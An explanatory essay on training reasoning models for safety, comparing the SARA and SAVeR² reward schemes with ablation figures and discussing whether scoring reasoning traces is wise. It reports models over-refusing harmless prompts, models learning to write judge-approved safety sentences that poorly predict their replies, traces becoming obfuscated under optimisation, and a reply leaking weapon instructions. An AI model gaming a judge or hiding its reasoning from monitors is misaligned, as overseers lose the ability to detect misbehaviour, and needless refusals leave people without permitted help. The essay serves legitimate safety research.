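In one leak, a user asked about poisoning someone's food. The model's trace covered poisons, doses and ways to avoid detection before the decision to refuse. In one escape, a user asked for recipes that could exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*. The trace covered the game's setting and possible categories, but the reply included instructions for real weapons.

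These examples show that harmful content in a trace differs from a wrong verdict. In the leak, the model reached the right decision, but its trace contained dangerous information. In the escape, the model didn't contradict a safety assessment, since it had apparently not recognised any danger in its trace. Zhou and colleagues could count the leak's trace as safe if the decision to refuse appeared in a single sentence, while Li and colleagues count it as harmful, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable.

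On average, traces scored as more harmful than replies in all 15 models. The largest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 0.028 points per principle, or about half a point per prompt over all 20 principles. The gap was small because most traces and replies had low scores on most principles.

The averages can also be misleading about severe cases. On a separate set of 2,000 prompts, a distilled 1.5B model wrote 551 harmful traces and 587 harmful replies, so at least 36 harmful replies followed a trace that was not harmful. Checking only the traces would have missed those replies, even though this model's traces were more harmful than its replies on average.

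### Rewarding the trace as well as the reply

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SARA, uses reinforcement learning to score the trace as well as the reply. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ × T × E + ½ × A.

T is a guard model's estimate that the trace is safe, and A is its estimate that the reply is safe. E rewards early recognition of harm:

E = 1 − k/N,

where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number that come before the first safety-aware one. If there is none, E is 0. Suppose a trace has 20 sentences and the sixth is the first safety-aware one, so E is 0.75. With T at 0.8 and A at 0.9, the reward is 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on how fully the model avoids refusing.

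No part of SARA's reward compares the trace with the reply, although Zhou and colleagues say that SARA enforces consistency. The reward is 0.5 when either one is perfect and the other is harmful. The trace and the reply agree more often after training because the reward pushes each separately towards safety.

They trained DS-Qwen3-8B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests and repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. Each cell shows the result on StrongReject under adversarial pressure, followed by the result on SafeChain in ordinary use.

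| What the reward covers on harmful requests | Traces with a safety-aware sentence (%) | Unsafe replies (%) | Mismatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.4 / 56.6 | 12.1 / 20.2 | 33.2 / 15.0 |
| Reply only | 57.8 / 71.0 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 29.1 / 3.7 |
| Safety of the trace only | 64.2 / 65.4 | 0.6 / 2.6 | 15.6 / 4.0 |
| Early recognition only | 71.6 / 71.4 | 6.7 / 12.6 | 18.5 / 8.2 |
| All three (SARA) | 75.1 / 72.8 | 2.6 / 4.6 | 14.7 / 3.6 |

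Under pressure, SARA halves the mismatch rate compared with rewarding only the reply, but in ordinary use the rates are almost the same. The version rewarded only for its replies gave fewer unsafe replies in both tests, and the same was true for DS-Qwen2-14B. If the trace stays hidden and the main concern is what users receive, SARA's better agreement between trace and reply doesn't make up for its higher number of unsafe replies. SARA did reduce over-refusal on XSTest more for the 8B model, from 33.6% to 12.0%, compared with 24.0% for the reply-only version.

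The judge that checks for safety-aware sentences also supplies part of SARA's reward, so some of the improvement in the first column may come from learning what this judge accepts.

*SAVeR²* includes a reward for agreement itself. For harmful requests, the total is the sum of four scores with equal weights:

1. **Safety reasoning:** the trace explicitly assesses whether the request is safe.
2. **Harmlessness:** neither the trace nor the reply contains harmful content.
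3. **Consistency:** the safety analysis in the trace agrees with the reply.
4. **Usefulness:** the reply offers constructive advice as well as a clear refusal.

GPT-4o gives the scores. For every score except consistency, another model first writes guidance for each request, such as what a good assessment should mention. The other scores are needed because a harmful trace followed by a harmful reply is still consistent.

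The training also tries to prevent safety updates from damaging the model's reasoning. If g is the gradient for safety and r the gradient for reasoning, the method replaces g with

g′ = g − [min(0, g · r) / ‖r‖²] r.

The formula changes g only when the two gradients conflict, by removing the part of g that opposes r. For example, if g = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The distilled 7B model's average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%.

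Rewarding the reasoning directly greatly improved the traces. On a benchmark that checks both the reply and the trace, the untrained 7B model gave safe replies 71.8% of the time, and its traces showed proper awareness of the risk 24.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a single score for overall safety raised these figures to 98.8% and 27.3%, while SAVeR² raised them to 98.9% and 77.9%. The 671B version of R1 already gave safe replies 94.6% of the time, but its score for risk awareness rose from 38.0% to 73.0%.

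Without the consistency score, the 7B model gave unsafe replies to 7.2% of StrongREJECT requests instead of 0.4%, and to 6.8% of WildJailbreak requests instead of 1.6%. This suggests that the score helps, but removing it also lowered the model's result on a programming test from 33.7% to 30.1%, so some of the increase in unsafe replies may come from variation between training runs. The main results don't include a mismatch rate like Zhou and colleagues', which would have directly tested whether the score serves its purpose.

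The version that produced the headline safety results refused 42% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 3% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data, and rewarding the model for recognising and answering them, cut this to 10%. Unsafe replies then rose to 3.5% on StrongREJECT and 4.4% on WildJailbreak, still far below the untrained model's rates.

### Should training score the trace?

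The main argument for scoring the trace is that rewarding only the reply can leave the reasoning almost unchanged, as SAVeR²'s comparison shows. In experiments, altering a trace can change the reply, so better reasoning should also lead to better behaviour. SARA provides some support for this. The version rewarded only for the safety of its trace cut unsafe replies under pressure from 12.1% to 0.6%, even though nothing scored its replies to harmful requests during training.

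The main objection is that a judge can reward only the words in a trace. A model might learn to write an acceptable assessment whatever it does next, which would make the trace less useful for finding problems. The early-recognition version of SARA shows how this could begin. It wrote safety-aware sentences in ordinary use about as often as the version rewarded only for its replies, but it gave unsafe replies about ten times as often (12.6% against 1.2%). It was still safer than the untrained model, so the sentences weren't meaningless, but they were a poor guide to how safe the replies would be.

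Li and colleagues' own remedy produces a similar gap, although it involves no reward. They shift a model's activations away from harmful content while it processes the prompt. On 2,000 prompts, this cut MiMo-7B's harmful traces from 237 to 54, but its harmful replies only from 212 to 161. At least 107 of those 161 replies must have followed traces that did not count as harmful. A developer who checked only the traces would greatly overestimate the improvement.

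Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the concern in their review of earlier work. They cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that traces can become obfuscated under optimisation pressure. They also cite research on models that hide information in their traces. But their main experiments don't test whether SARA has this effect.

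For this reason, OpenAI hides the trace from the judge during the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that the company's graders do not see the trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, from the same month, reports a decrease in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes. If Astra's graders did not see the trace either, hiding it from them was not enough to keep it as informative as before. Training on replies alone can change how a model reasons, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the reply.

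The risk from scoring traces also depends on what developers need them for. When someone asks a chatbot for harmful instructions, a guard can check the reply for them, so a misleading trace does limited damage. A misleading trace matters much more when an agent might cheat on a task or act against its instructions without leaving clear evidence in the result, because the trace may be the best way to find out. It remains uncertain whether training a model to write approved reasoning about harmful requests would also make its reasoning less revealing in those other situations.

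Researchers could test this by editing the traces of a trained model and checking whether its replies change to match. They could also use judges that had no part in training, and look for kinds of misbehaviour that training didn't cover. Until someone runs these tests, supervised examples like those of Yong and Bach or Mao and colleagues seem a more cautious way to improve the reasoning. They still shape what the model writes, but they don't reward it for finding new wording that satisfies a judge.
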